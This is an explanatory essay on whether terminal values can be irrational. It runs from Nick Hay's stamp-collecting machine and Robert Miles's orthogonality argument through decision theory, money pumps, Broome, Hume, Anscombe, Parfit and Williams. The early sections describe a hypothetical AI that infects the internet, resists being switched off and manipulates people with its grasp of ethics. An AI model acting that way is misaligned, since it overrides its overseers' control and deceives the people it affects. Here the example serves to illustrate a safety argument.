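# Can a terminal value be stupid or irrational? Means, ends and shared human values

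## What it means to call a goal stupid

A terminal value is something an agent wants for its own sake. People often call one another's terminal values stupid, as when a man devotes his life to model railways and his brother says he has wasted it. Philosophers disagree about whether such a criticism can ever be correct. Some hold that only the means a person takes can be irrational, while others hold that certain ends are irrational whatever else the person wants. The dispute also matters in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend for them, because people there commonly argue that a terminal value cannot be stupid. A popular version of that argument uses the example of a machine that collects stamps.

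### The stamp collector

Computer scientist Nick Hay described the machine in an article quoted in the Lifeboat Foundation's *Nick J. Hay, M.S*. A stamp enthusiast connects a device to the internet for one year. For every sequence of data packets it could send, the device uses a model of the universe to work out the final state of the world and count the stamps. It then sends the sequence with the highest count. Hay foresaw the complaint that infecting the internet to get stamps "seems stupid", and that the device would surely wonder whether there was some better goal. He replied that the design includes no step for wondering. The device selects the output that leads to the most stamps, and his story ends with a world full of them.

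Robert Miles, who explains AI safety on YouTube, presented the device in an episode of the channel Computerphile that first appeared on 17 June 2015, according to TheTVDB's *Deadly Truth of General AI?* (2020). Over the following years, viewers wrote to tell him that the device was stupid. They said a machine did not count as highly intelligent if its goal was so simple or if it could not choose its own goals. Other viewers thought that moral reasoning takes intelligence, so a superintelligent machine would be better at it than people and there was nothing to fear. Miles answered both groups in a 2018 video.

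### Miles's reply

David Hume noticed a gap between statements about what is the case and statements about what ought to be. The facts that it is snowing and that it is cold when it snows imply that it is cold outside. "It is snowing, so you ought to put on a coat" sounds just as good, but it lacks a premise. A speaker can add that snow means cold, that going out in the cold without a coat means freezing, and that freezing means death, but no number of such facts implies that you ought to put on a coat. The conclusion follows only if the speaker adds a second "ought", for instance that you ought to stay alive.

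Miles then defines intelligence as whatever allows an agent to choose actions that achieve its goals. To choose well, an agent needs to answer questions of fact about what the world is like, what will happen next, and what would happen if it took a given action. Hume's gap between is and ought separates these questions from the agent's goals, so getting better at answering them does not produce goals.

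On this definition, stupidity is always a failure relative to something. Miles judges beliefs against the evidence and actions against the person's goals. Someone who looks out at deep snow and a snowman and thinks "what a warm, sunny day" has a stupid belief, because the evidence against it is in plain view. Walking into the snow without a coat is stupid if you are going out to sunbathe, but sensible if you have just left a sauna and want to cool down. The consequences are the same in both cases, so nobody can tell whether the action is stupid without knowing what the person wanted.

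Instrumental goals, which an agent wants because they help bring about something else it wants, work the same way. If you want to visit a distant town, finding a train station is a good instrumental goal and finding a pogo stick is a stupid one. If you want to have fun, the pogo stick may be fine.

Miles says there is nothing to judge a terminal goal against. Collecting stamps looks stupid to people because it would be a hopeless way to get what they want, but pursuing nearly anything people care about would be an equally hopeless way to collect stamps. He takes this to support the orthogonality thesis, the claim that an agent at any level of intelligence could have almost any terminal goal.

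He lets viewers define "intelligence" so that a machine with a simple goal fails to qualify, but says a machine that outmanoeuvres every attempt to switch it off will kill them whichever definition they use. He gives a similar answer about moral reasoning. The stamp collector could understand human ethics perfectly and use that understanding to manipulate people into giving it stamps.

Miles's phrase "nothing to judge it against" may mean only that the agent has no further goal behind a terminal goal. That is true by definition, since a goal with another goal behind it would be instrumental. But if he means that no standard of any kind applies, the definition does not establish that. He judges beliefs against evidence, which is not one of the agent's goals, so it seems fair to ask whether ends might also be judged against something other than goals. Miles could cite Hume's gap and reply that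 any standard for ends would be an "ought", which cannot be derived from facts alone. But "beliefs ought to fit the evidence" looks like an "ought" too, and he accepts it without deriving it. He might say that true beliefs matter only because they help agents get what they want. In that case evidence would not be an independent standard, because its importance would depend on the agent's goals.

### The goal that nobody mentions

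Miles remarks in passing that calling an action stupid does not feel like a statement about goals, and that people rarely say which goal they have in mind. He explains that speakers are nearly always talking about other people, who tend to want similar things, so the goal can go unstated. For example, someone telling a friend to put on a coat does not need to add "assuming you would like to stay warm."

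In *What is stupid?*, Aczel, Palfi and Kekecs (2015) studied how people use the word by gathering stories from news sites, blogs, forums and students' daily reports in which someone called an action stupid. Raters classified the causes in 168 of the stories, and three kinds of case emerged: confidence that exceeded the actor's ability, inattention, and lack of control. Live Science's *How Stupid Can You Be?* illustrates inattention with walking out of a shop without paying for the groceries, and lack of control with taking a third slice of cake when you know it will make you ill. The raters saw more stupidity where the actor bore more responsibility or the consequences were worse.

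Aczel and colleagues conclude that people call an action stupid when it violates their expectations. The person doing it may have different expectations, as Live Science reports. This fits Miles's account quite well but supports it only weakly. The judgements came from students in Hungary, a limitation the British Psychological Society points out. More seriously, the researchers kept only stories in which "stupid" described an action or a decision, so the study cannot show what people mean when they call an end stupid.

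Miles uses the shorthand to explain away the impression that stupidity is absolute. The same observation could also count against his conclusion, at least for people. Unlike the stamp collector, whose only goal is stamps, a man who gives up his family and his health for stamps probably wants other things as well, or would if he thought about it, and a critic who shares those wants might appeal to them. The similarity among human beings might therefore supply the missing standard for judging human ends, but that depends on how much people share and on whether someone who lacks a common human value has made a mistake or is merely unusual.

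### Ends, means and the standards for them

In *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2007) explains the distinction with the example of a sick sister. You want to give her penicillin because you expect it to cure her pneumonia. If you expected it to kill her, you would fight to keep it away from her. Your wish for her to live doesn't depend on any such expectation. If saving her would cause a black hole to swallow the Earth, you would let her die, but your wish to save her would still be terminal, because other values can outweigh a value without making it a means to them.

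A small calculation makes the difference exact. Let U(O) be the utility of an outcome O, a number for how much the agent values it, and let P(O | A) be the probability of that outcome if the agent takes action A. The expected utility of the action is the sum over all the outcomes:

EU(A) = Σ U(O) × P(O | A)

Yudkowsky gives the sister's survival a utility of 1 and her death a utility of 0. Her chance of living is 90 per cent with penicillin and 30 per cent without it. Giving the drug therefore has an expected utility of 0.9, compared with 0.3 for withholding it, so the agent gives it.

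The agent could go wrong here in two ways. It could get the probabilities wrong despite good evidence, which is a failure of epistemic rationality (forming beliefs that fit the evidence). It could also have the right probabilities but pick the action with the lower score, which is a failure of instrumental rationality (choosing means that serve one's ends well, given one's beliefs). If we swap the two utilities, so that the agent values the sister's death at 1 and her survival at 0, withholding the drug scores 0.7 and giving it scores 0.1. The agent then lets her die without any error in its arithmetic, because the formula takes the utilities as given.

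Philosophers disagree about whether there is a standard for the rationality of ends themselves, also known as terminal rationality. The philosopher Donald Hubin calls a desire irrational if it is open to rational criticism, and noninstrumentally irrational if that criticism does not depend on the effects of having the desire. Someone who tells a gambler that he will lose his house is criticizing the effects of his habit. To show that an end is irrational in itself, a critic would have to find a fault that remained even if the desire did no damage to anything else the person wanted.

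Hubin also imagines a woman who has so often turned on a tap and enjoyed a cool drink that she now wants to turn on taps just to turn them on. Her desire began as a means and has become an end. It is an end because of how it now relates to her other desires and beliefs, whatever its history. She is a human counterpart of the stamp collector, though she presumably has much else in her life.

The sociologist Max Weber used "value rationality" to mean acting out of a conscious belief that the act itself is worthwhile, whatever its chance of success. His term describes how a person acts on a value, whereas the rationality of ends is a standard for judging whether it is rational to have that value.

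People's motives are less tidy than these terms suggest. According to the Alignment Forum's *Terminal Value*, nobody knows how well the concept fits living things. English also blurs the distinction between means and ends, because "want" covers both the penicillin and the sister's life it is meant to save.

### Four verdicts in one word

The psychologist Jonathan Baron, quoted by Aczel and colleagues, thought that people who call a political leader stupid for some action mean that he is irrational, not that he thinks slowly or has a poor memory. The word has at least three other meanings, and a critic who does not say which one he intends can win an argument about one meaning and wrongly believe he has settled the others.

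An action may simply be **ineffective**. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Instrumental Rationality* (2013) describes a woman who wants a gin and tonic and mixes one from a bottle that contains petrol. Drinking it will not get her what she wants. Yet her intention fits her desire and her belief, and if the bottle looked and was labelled like any other gin, she has done nothing unreasonable. Parfit (2001) similarly holds that facts determine what people have reason to do, while the rationality of what they do depends on their beliefs.

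In the least disputed sense, a person is **irrational** when his own attitudes conflict. Way, in *Instrumental Rationality*, describes someone who decides to give up smoking but takes no means to that end. He fails by the standard of his own decision, so an observer can see the problem without having an opinion about tobacco. Kiesewetter and Worsnip, in *Structural Rationality*, group this kind of failure with inconsistent belief, as when a man believes that he is a great cook, that great cooks never overcook eggs, and that he has overcooked the eggs. The stamp collector, at least as Hay describes it, has no such conflict. Anyone who calls it irrational must mean that its end is irrational, which is a much stronger claim.

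People can also be mistaken about what they value. A campaigner for gun control might believe that she wants less crime for its own sake. Yudkowsky suggests testing such beliefs with hypothetical choices, and she might discover that she cares about crime only because it takes lives and reduces happiness. He thinks errors like hers are common, since people do not keep a full record of where their values came from. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, likewise suggests that people often let their final goals drift because they do not know precisely what those goals are. A defender of Miles can accept the campaigner's case without calling a terminal value stupid, because her mistake was a false belief about herself, and Miles included beliefs in his list of things that can be stupid.

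Finally, a goal may be **morally wrong**. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a madman whose strongest desire is to start a nuclear war and who knows that pressing a certain button will do it. His plan would work, and his intention to press the button fits everything else he wants and believes. He ought to press it if what a person ought to do depends only on his own desires, but presumably not if it depends on what is valuable independently of anyone's desires. "Stupid" is an oddly mild word for him, and most people who used it would be expressing horror at what he wants. Showing that his goal is monstrous does not settle whether he is also irrational.

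## Instrumental rationality and how far its criticism reaches

The madman who intends to press the button is instrumentally rational. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also describes an instrumentally irrational version of him. This madman intends to start a war and believes he will start one only if he intends to launch a missile, yet he refuses to intend the launch. Everyone should be glad that he refuses, but his attitudes conflict. Either intending the launch or giving up his intention to start a war would make him instrumentally rational.

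### The means-end requirement

Put roughly, if you intend an end and believe that some means is necessary for it, you must intend the means or give up the end. Philosophers state the violation more carefully. You are instrumentally incoherent at a given time if, at that time:

- you intend to do E;
- you believe that you will do E only if you now intend to do M; and
- you do not intend to do M.

These conditions exclude people who only look incoherent. The belief has to be about a necessary means, because someone who intends to go to Alaska and knows that a flight would get her there may still refuse to fly if she prefers to go by sea. A dentist who intends to pull a tooth has to intend to use her instruments, but she doesn't have to intend the pain she knows she will cause, since the tooth will come out whether or not she intends the pain. A new doctoral student need not intend today to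 submit the final paperwork for her degree, provided she trusts herself to do it when the time comes. Joseph Raz suspects that so many conditions leave people few opportunities to be instrumentally incoherent.

The requirement concerns intentions because a person's rationality depends only on her mind, as Broome explains in *Practical reason*. If you intend the means but a locked door stops you, you fail to reach your end without being irrational.

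Philosophers disagree about how to read the word "requires". On the narrow-scope reading, if you intend the end and have the belief, then rationality requires you to intend the means. On the wide-scope reading, rationality requires that, if you intend the end and have the belief, you intend the means. Only the narrow reading lets us conclude, from the madman's intention and belief, that rationality requires him to intend the launch. If people ought to do what rationality requires, he has then made it true that he ought to intend the launch merely by deciding to start a war. Philosophers call this bootstrapping, and most of them find it unacceptable.

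John Broome and others therefore prefer the wide-scope reading, which forbids only the combination of attitudes. The madman can comply by intending the launch, by giving up the war, or by ceasing to believe the launch is necessary, and the requirement doesn't favor any of these. Kiesewetter and Worsnip give a parallel case about belief, in which Ravi thinks all taxes are illegitimate but also thinks income taxes are legitimate. A left-liberal and an anarcho-capitalist will disagree about which belief he should drop, but they can agree that he shouldn't hold both. Likewise, a critic who wants the madman to give up the war in particular needs a further premise.

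One objection to the wide-scope reading is that it treats every way of resolving the incoherence as equally acceptable. Imagine a man who intends to run a marathon but hates training. He could become coherent by persuading himself that nobody needs to train, which seems worse than either training or withdrawing from the race. Defenders answer that separate rules govern which attitudes a person may base on which others, and that his new belief breaks one of them.

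The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Problems for Wide-Scoping* raises a harder case. A ruler intends to stay in power, believes that to do so he must intend to kill his rival, and cannot change either attitude. He can be coherent only by intending the murder. If people ought to be coherent, and ought to take any necessary means to what they ought to do, then he ought to intend it. Michael Bratman replies that we have reason to be coherent because we have reason to govern ourselves, and that a man who cannot revise an end is not governing himself in that part of his life, so he no longer has that reason to be coherent there. But the ruler might not know that he is stuck, and might decide on the murder after careful deliberation, which looks like self-government.

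Nick Hay's stamp collector is like the ruler because no step in its design revises its goal. If someone found it incoherent, it could fix this only by getting better at collecting stamps.

Christine Korsgaard asks what authority the requirement to take the means to one's ends has over someone who ignores it. Philosophers largely agree, though, that an incoherent person violates some requirement.

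### Efficiency depends on the end

The means-end requirement covers only means a person believes are necessary. Most choices are between several means with different odds, and nobody can say which is most efficient without knowing how the person values the possible results.

Suppose a dealer offers a choice. Option A gives 90 stamps for certain. Option B gives 200 stamps or none, at even odds. For a collector who values stamps linearly, so that every stamp is worth as much as the last, the expected utilities are:

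EU(A) = 90

EU(B) = 0.5 × 200 + 0.5 × 0 = 100

He should take B. For another collector, the value of a collection is the square root of the number of stamps in it:

EU(A) = √90 ≈ 9.49

EU(B) = 0.5 × √200 + 0.5 × √0 ≈ 7.07

She should take A. The first 90 stamps are worth 9.49 to her and the next 110 add only about 4.65, so a chance of the larger number does not make up for the risk of getting nothing. She would give up B for any certain number above 50, since √50 is about 7.07, the same as B's value to her. He would give it up only for more than 100. They disagree about every certain offer between 50 and 100 stamps, and neither has made a mistake.

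A third collector has an album with exactly 200 spaces and no use for it until it is full. A would be worth nothing to him even if the dealer raised it to 199. B gives him an even chance of filling the album.

Taking A gives up ten stamps on average. The linear collector would be choosing badly if he took A, but the woman who takes it can't be criticized on that ground, because she was not trying to get the most stamps on average.

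### Preferences that run in a circle

Decision theorists usually require preferences to be transitive, which means that if you prefer X to Y and Y to Z, you also prefer X to Z. Preferences that run in a circle break this rule. Suppose a collector prefers a red stamp to a blue one, the blue one to a green one, and the green one to the red. Each time, she would pay a coin to swap the stamp she has for the one she prefers. She starts with the red stamp, and a trader makes her three offers:

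1. She pays one coin to swap red for green.
2. She pays one coin to swap green for blue.
3. She pays one coin to swap blue for red.

She now has the stamp she started with and three fewer coins, and the trader can repeat the same trades. Philosophers call this a money pump. Kiesewetter and Worsnip note that in theory the trader could extract an infinite amount of money, and they cite Davidson, McKinsey and Suppes (1955) and a 2022 book by Gustafsson for the argument.

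The argument works only if the collector cares about her coins, since otherwise she has lost nothing she values. So the objection to her circular preferences is that they make her lose something else she wants.

It also assumes that she considers each swap on its own. Suppose instead that she knows which offers are coming and that the trader will leave as soon as she refuses one. She can then reason backwards. If she reaches the third offer she will accept it, so accepting the second leads to the red stamp at a total cost of three coins. Refusing the second leaves her with the green stamp at a cost of one. She prefers green to red, so she will refuse. The first offer therefore amounts to buying the green stamp for one coin, which she is happy to do. She buys it and stops. Her preferences are still circular, but the trader has not pumped her. If he comes back the next day with offers she did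 not foresee, he may still pump her.

Critics have a more basic doubt, because the pump requires a trader who knows all of a person's preferences, and she will almost certainly never meet one. Kiesewetter and Worsnip report that several philosophers find it hard to see how a loss that will never happen could make her irrational now. On this view, the pump only reveals a fault that was already there. Also, not every kind of incoherence exposes a person to a pump. Someone who believes she ought to do something and does not intend to do it is incoherent, but there is no obvious way to make money from her.

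The critics seem right that the argument doesn't need the trader. Suppose the collector chooses from all three stamps at once, with no coins involved. Whichever one she picks, she prefers another, so she cannot use her preferences to decide.

Dropping any one of the three preferences would break the circle, so the argument gives her no reason to think that a particular one, such as her preference for green over red, is irrational. The argument also doesn't apply to Hay's machine, which ranks outcomes by the number of stamps in them and so can't have circular preferences.

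### Criticism of what looks like an end

Instrumental criticism can sometimes reach a goal that its owner regards as terminal, for example by showing that he has mistaken a means for an end. Imagine a man who joined a stamp club, enjoyed his Sundays there, and came to believe that he wanted stamps for their own sake. He now buys them online, alone, and gets far more than he did at the club, but he is miserable. His wife might ask whether he would still want the stamps if collecting them never brought him any company. If he would not, company was the end all along, and buying online is a bad means to it. If he would, then stamps are one of his ends, as turning on taps is for Hubin's woman, and this criticism does not apply to them.

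Another way is to show that two ends conflict. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a man whose strongest desire is for health, but who intends out of habit to have a smoke and believes that he must light up to do so. If he then intends to light up, that intention is coherent with his intention to smoke, because lighting up is the means to it. But it does not fit his desires as a whole. On the view that people ought to do what would best satisfy their desires as a whole, given their beliefs, he ought not to light up.

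Many accusations of stupidity probably amount to saying that someone is neglecting what he cares about more. Suppose a father values an evening with his daughter at 5 and an evening at a stamp auction at 3. If he keeps going to the auction, a friend can point out that he is neglecting what he values more, and he has reason to listen. If the numbers are reversed, the friend may be appalled but has no instrumental criticism to offer. Even in the first case, the friend has shown only that the father should not go tonight, not that wanting to go is irrational. On an evening when his daughter is away, the same wish would be a good reason to go.

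### Caring less about the later future

Ahmed (2018), in *Rationality and Future Discounting*, argues that one pattern of caring about one's own future is open to criticism, even though how much a person cares about her future seems to be a matter of what she ultimately values.

Most people would rather have $100 now than in a year, and they may have ordinary reasons. The money could earn interest, they may expect to be richer next year and need it less, or they might die first. Ahmed sets these reasons aside by measuring benefits in units of well-being that a person is certain to enjoy. If she still prefers the earlier benefit, knowing that the later one will be just as good when it comes, she has what he calls a pure time preference.

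Parfit thought such a preference could be rational. In his view, your reasons for special concern about your future self come partly from the direct psychological connections between you now and you then, such as lasting memories, beliefs and character traits. These connections become fewer over time, so you may reasonably care less about yourself in the distant future.

Ahmed's reply begins with Alice, who cares less about later benefits in an uneven way. When a one-day wait is still two days off, she values a unit of well-being after the wait at 0.8 of a unit before it. When the same wait is only one day off, she values the later unit at just 0.2. On Monday she is looking forward to 60 units on Wednesday and 60 on Thursday. She then accepts two trades:

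| | Wednesday | Thursday |
|---|---|---|
| Before any trade | 60 | 60 |
| After Monday's trade | 40 | 90 |
| After Tuesday's trade | 50 | 50 |

On Monday she gives up 20 Wednesday units for 30 Thursday units, which seems a good deal because she values the 30 as much as 24 Wednesday units. By Tuesday she has become much less patient about the wait from Wednesday to Thursday. She gives up 40 Thursday units, which she now values at only 8, for 10 Wednesday units. She ends up ten units worse off on each day.

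Unlike the collector with the circular preferences, Alice cannot protect herself by looking ahead, as Ahmed points out. Suppose she sees on Monday that she will accept Tuesday's trade whatever she does now. If she refuses Monday's trade, she will finish with 70 units on Wednesday and 20 on Thursday, which by her Monday standards is worth 70 + 0.8 × 20 = 86. If she accepts it, she will finish with 50 on each day, which is worth 50 + 0.8 × 50 = 90. So she accepts Monday's trade even though she knows where it leads.

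Alice can be exploited because her impatience is uneven, not because it is strong. If Alice always valued each day's well-being at a fifth of the previous day's, she would care very little about next month, but nobody could exploit her in this way. The argument therefore does not show that a person must care about her later life to any minimum degree.

Ahmed thinks Parfit's reason for caring less about the future leads to the uneven pattern, because psychological connections do not all fade at the same rate. He compares a person to a lump that is half polonium-212, which decays very quickly, and half uranium-235, which decays very slowly. The lump loses a large share of its original atoms early on, then decays more slowly once most of the polonium has gone. Memories of ordinary experiences might be like the polonium, and character traits like the uranium. Suppose Alice loses half her memories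 and a fifth of her character traits every day, which Ahmed admits is absurdly fast, and gives the two equal weight. If she values her future in proportion to the surviving connections, a one-day wait that starts tomorrow has a discount value of 0.68, and one that starts the day after has a value of 0.72. A trader can exploit any difference between these values, even one this small.

The argument assumes that Alice is equally patient at all times, meaning that she always takes the same attitude to a benefit a given time away. If she became more patient at the right rate as she aged, her relative valuation of Wednesday and Thursday would stay the same and the trap would fail. Ahmed finds this escape unattractive because he sees no reason why her age should affect how much she ought to care about next week, and Parfit's connections do not supply one.

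Someone might also object that people don't know how fast their memories decay compared with their character. Ahmed answers that Parfit was describing how people ought to care about the future, so his account should also hold for someone who did know.

Ahmed concludes only that being exploitable gives us a reason to call Alice's preferences irrational, though he says they are certainly inefficient. The criticism still depends on what she wants, since her trades leave her with less well-being on two days she cares about. Someone who cared about neither day would lose nothing by making the same trades.

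### Broome's problem for the moderate Humean

The trader's claim in the money pump that the collector is back where she began is true only if the red stamp she ends up with counts as the same outcome as the one she started with. In *Can a Humean be moderate?* (1993), Broome bases an objection to followers of Hume on a similar question about when two outcomes count as the same.

A Humean, as Broome uses the word, believes that no preference is irrational on its own, not even preferring the destruction of the world to a scratch on your little finger. An extreme Humean puts no rational limits on combinations of preferences either. A moderate Humean thinks some preferences cannot rationally go together, such as preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A. She also thinks that if you care about two actions only for their results, it is irrational to prefer the one whose result you like less. Robert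 Miles's view of stupidity is close to the moderate one, because he criticises means and beliefs but not terminal goals. Broome argues that the moderate view collapses into the extreme one.

Mamou (2018), in *Rational Preferences and Reindividuation of Relevant Alternatives in Decision Theory*, sets out Broome's example. Maurice can spend his holiday at home, in Rome or in the mountains. Given a choice between home and Rome, he prefers home. Between Rome and mountaineering, he prefers Rome. Between mountaineering and home, he prefers mountaineering. His preferences seem to run in a circle:

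home > Rome > mountaineering > home

Maurice says there is no circle. If he stays at home when he could have gone mountaineering, he looks like a coward, and if he stays at home when he could have gone to Rome, he does not. He treats these as two different outcomes, which puts his preferences in a straight line:

home (when offered Rome) > Rome > mountaineering > home (when offered mountaineering)

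A finer description of this sort is often reasonable. Amartya Sen gives the example of a guest who takes one of two desserts and leaves the other for his host. He takes a big apple over an orange and an orange over a small apple, but when the choice is between the two apples he politely takes the small one. Nobody would call him irrational, because taking the small apple and leaving the big one for his host is different from just having a small apple.

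But if everyone may use this device without limit, it can excuse any set of choices. If we label each of Maurice's three options with the alternative he turns down by choosing it, the three options become six, and each appears in only one of his choices. Three choices between separate pairs cannot form a circle, so he could have chosen in any way without being inconsistent. The requirement of transitivity would then rule out no choices, a difficulty that Mamou's paper, following Broome, calls the "emptiness problem".

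The difficulty affects findings about human choice. In an experiment by Tversky and Kahneman, a disease is expected to kill 600 people. Most people choose a programme that will save 200 of them over one with a one-third chance of saving all 600. When the options are described in terms of deaths, most people prefer a one-third chance that nobody will die to the certainty that 400 will. Psychologists treat this as an inconsistency, which it is only if "200 people will be saved" and "400 people will die" describe the same outcome. Someone who could redescribe outcomes freely might deny that they do.

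Broome offers two ways to stop this. We could count two outcomes as different only if some difference between them makes it rational to prefer one to the other. Or we could let Maurice distinguish as many outcomes as he likes, but require him to be indifferent between any two unless some difference between them makes a preference rational. Both rules require a judgement about which differences it is rational to care about. A moderate Humean seems unable to make that judgement, since she holds that no preference is irrational on its own. Broome concludes that she must either become an extreme Humean or stop being a Humean.

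James Dreier defends her by proposing to ask Maurice whether he actually cares about how going to the mountains relates to staying at home. If Maurice never noticed the circle in his preferences, or noticed it and didn't care, they are irrational after all. To check, Dreier would ask him to compare mountaineering with staying at home in a case where the alternative to home was Rome. Nobody could ever face that choice, but if Maurice prefers being at home in that comparison, his story is consistent.

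Mamou objects by describing Mauricette, who makes the same three choices for different reasons. She loves skiing, so she prefers the mountains to home, and she loves Rome even more. But going to Rome makes her homesick when she could have stayed at home. Her choices seem as reasonable as Maurice's, yet nothing in her story suggests that she would prefer home in Dreier's comparison, so the check relies on the wrong comparison in her case.

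Mamou's own defence is that decision theory assumes a description that already includes everything the agent cares about. In a textbook problem about bets on the colour of a ball, for example, the author assumes that the player wants the money and gets no pleasure from the colours. Maurice can say that the short list of three outcomes is complete, in which case his preferences are irrational, or that the longer list is, in which case they are fine, but he cannot say both. Decision theory does not decide which list is correct. Neither does a moderate Humean, who claims only that preferences should be consistent under the correct description. Mamou admits that an opponent of Hume might still win the argument about how to choose that description.

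The Humean's best reply is that the correct description depends on what the agent actually cares about, whether or not it is rational to care about it. That is a question of fact, which Maurice can get wrong or lie about. A friend could test his answer by promising him that nobody will ever find out he turned down the mountains. If he was afraid of looking like a coward, he should now be happy to stay at home. If he still heads for the mountains, the fear was probably an excuse, and unless he has some other reason, his preferences are circular. The friend can conclude this without judging whether a fear of looking cowardly is sensible.

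This reply makes coherence a real constraint on most people, because most people do not care about every difference a philosopher could invent to excuse them. It doesn't work against someone who does care about such differences. Suppose the stamp collector, three coins poorer, says that a red stamp she got in exchange for a blue one is worth more to her than the red stamp she started with, and everything else she does bears this out. The Humean has to accept that she bought something she wanted and that the trader did not cheat her. Anyone who still thinks she is irrational is criticising what she cares about, and consistency alone does not support that criticism.

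## Whether an end can be irrational in itself

A critic who calls the stamp collector irrational even though her preferences are consistent needs a standard for judging what she cares about. David Hume argued in *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40) that reason cannot supply one. His argument (2.3.3) concerns the passions, a word he used for desires and preferences as well as for emotions such as anger. It is separate from his argument later in the book about the gap between "is" and "ought", which Robert Miles uses to argue that terminal goals cannot be stupid.

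### Reason and the passions

Hume's argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Reason judges truth and falsehood, so only something that can be true or false can be contrary to reason.
2. A passion represents nothing, so it cannot be true or false.
3. Therefore no passion is contrary to reason.

Hume supported the claim that passions represent nothing by comparing being angry to being thirsty or more than five feet tall. Each is simply a condition a person is in. Anger therefore can't be wrong in the way that a belief that it is raining can be wrong, by misrepresenting the weather.

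*Rationality and Time Bias* (Podgorski, 2025) quotes the passage in which Hume drew out the consequences of his view. Hume held that it is not unreasonable for a man to prefer "the destruction of the whole world" to a scratch on his finger, to choose his own ruin to spare a stranger some slight uneasiness, or to prefer a lesser good to a greater one while admitting that it is lesser. Hume did not think that someone who would let the world end was a decent person, but he thought that the fault lay in the man's feelings and that we condemn him with feelings of our own.

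Hume allowed two exceptions. A passion may rest on a false belief, as when a man wants a fruit because he thinks it is delicious, and stops wanting it when he learns that it is bitter. Or a person may choose means that will not achieve his end because he is wrong about what causes what. Hume added that even then, strictly speaking, the judgement is unreasonable and not the passion.

The exception for bad means covers only someone who misjudges causes and effects. It leaves out the madman who intends to start a war and knows that to do so he must intend to launch a missile, but still does not intend to launch it. All his beliefs are true, so if reason is concerned only with truth and falsehood, he has done nothing contrary to reason. Yet most philosophers think he is plainly irrational.

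The claim that passions represent nothing also needs correcting, because desires are about things, as your wish that your sister should live is about your sister. Elizabeth Anscombe's *Intention* (1957) offers a way to keep the contrast between desires and beliefs. A man shops from a list while a detective follows him and writes down what he puts in his basket. The two lists may end up identical. But if the man buys margarine and the detective writes "butter", the mistake is in the detective's record. If the shopping list has "butter" on it and the man buys margarine, the mistake is in what he did. A desire is like the shopping list. If your sister dies, your wish that she should live is unfulfilled, but it isn't false. A modern Humean can therefore say that desires do represent things, but not as already being the case, and the rest of the argument is unaffected.

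### The saucer of mud and the radios

Even the repaired premise is wrong if wanting something involves seeing it as good in some way, because a person could be mistaken about that. Anscombe herself thought that it does. She imagined a man who says he wants a saucer of mud. When asked what for, he says he doesn't want it for anything, he just wants it. If we took him seriously, we would keep looking for what he found desirable about it, perhaps that the mud is a symbol of something or that he would like to have something of his own. If he rejects every suggestion and says philosophers have shown that anything can be an object of desire, Anscombe thinks he is talking nonsense.

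Warren Quinn made a related point in *Putting Rationality in Its Place* (1993). He imagined being in an odd state that disposes him to turn on any radio he sees is off. He has no further purpose, such as hearing music or the news or avoiding silence. Quinn denied that this state gives him even a weak reason to turn on a radio. If he is right, a bare disposition to bring something about can't make it sensible to do so, and an ordinary desire must contain something more. Quinn thought this was an evaluation, a sense that the thing is worth having or doing.

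Hubin describes a similar case, a woman who wants to turn on taps just to turn them on. He counts her desire as an end, but Quinn would presumably ask what good she sees in doing so.

A Humean can answer that Quinn's man lacks more than an evaluation. He also lacks the feelings that usually come with wanting something, such as pleasure at the thought of getting it and disappointment at not getting it. Suppose he looks forward to finding radios that are off, and having to walk past one spoils his afternoon. He now seems to be an eccentric with a hobby, and he has some reason to turn the radios on. But his desire may not supply that reason. Derek Parfit, in *Rationality and Reasons*, points out that having a desire often makes fulfilling it pleasant or leaving it unfulfilled distressing. He thinks these further facts provide the reason.

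Neither the mud example nor the radio example shows, against Hume, that an end can be mistaken. Anscombe's man is unintelligible, which is not the same as irrational, and almost any answer, such as that he likes the smell, would have made sense of him. Even if every desire includes an impression that its object is good, that impression can be false only if there is a fact about whether the object is good. A Humean denies that there is such a fact, or says that the impression is one more feeling. At most, the examples show that desires resemble beliefs in one respect.

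### Reasons for wanting

Parfit (1984), in *Reasons and Persons*, objected to Hume's other premise, that reasoning is concerned only with beliefs. He argued that people also have reasons for acting, so a desire may be irrational simply because it gives the person who has it no reason to act. Like Hubin, he used "irrational" to mean open to rational criticism. He thought it irrational to want something that is in no respect worth wanting, and more irrational to want something worth avoiding.

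Parfit found few real examples of desires that are irrational in themselves. Many people at the edge of a precipice feel an urge to jump, though they have no wish to die. For some of them it is an urge to soar through the air, which Parfit thought well worth wanting, but for the others it may be irrational. He also discussed a claim that Japanese couples leap off precipices at the height of their ecstasy because they want their lives to end at the best point. He did not think this was clearly irrational. Thomas Nagel had imagined someone who wants there to be parsley on the moon. Parfit thought this was an excellent whim, but that wanting parsley in the sea would be a poor one.

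He held that bodily likes and dislikes are not irrational, however odd their pattern. Some people love cold showers and others hate them. Many can't bear the squeak of chalk but don't mind other squeaks that sound nearly the same.

A Humean can accept that people have reasons for acting but deny that these reasons apply to their ends, by holding that reasons for acting depend on what a person already wants. In *Rationality and Reasons* Parfit calls views of this kind desire-based and contrasts them with his own value-based view, on which reasons come from facts about what is worth achieving. The two kinds of view mostly support the same actions, because most of what people want is worth having. They differ on whether anyone has a reason to want one thing rather than another for its own sake. To test that, philosophers need an example of someone who wants something pointless without being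 confused or misinformed, which is why their examples are so peculiar.

### Williams's internal reasons

Bernard Williams gave the most influential desire-based account of reasons in *Internal and External Reasons* (1979). In his view, you have a reason to do something only if you could decide to do it by deliberating soundly from what already motivates you. He called this starting point your subjective motivational set, which includes your loyalties, projects, and habits of approving and disapproving as well as your desires.

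Sound deliberation corrects mistakes of fact. A woman who wants a gin and tonic and mistakes a bottle of petrol for gin thinks she has a reason to pour it, but she has none. Deliberation can also do more than find means to an end. It can help you fit two projects into one week, decide which of them matters more to you, or work out what would count as an entertaining evening. Imagining what something would be like can create a new desire or destroy an old one. A person's set of motivations can therefore change, and Williams thought there was no fixed limit to where deliberation might lead from it.

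Bernard Williams contrasted internal reasons with external ones, which a person would have whatever his motives. His example came from Henry James's story of Owen Wingrave, whose family urges him to join the army because all his male ancestors were soldiers. Owen hates everything about military life. If his family insists that he still has a reason to join, they are claiming an external reason.

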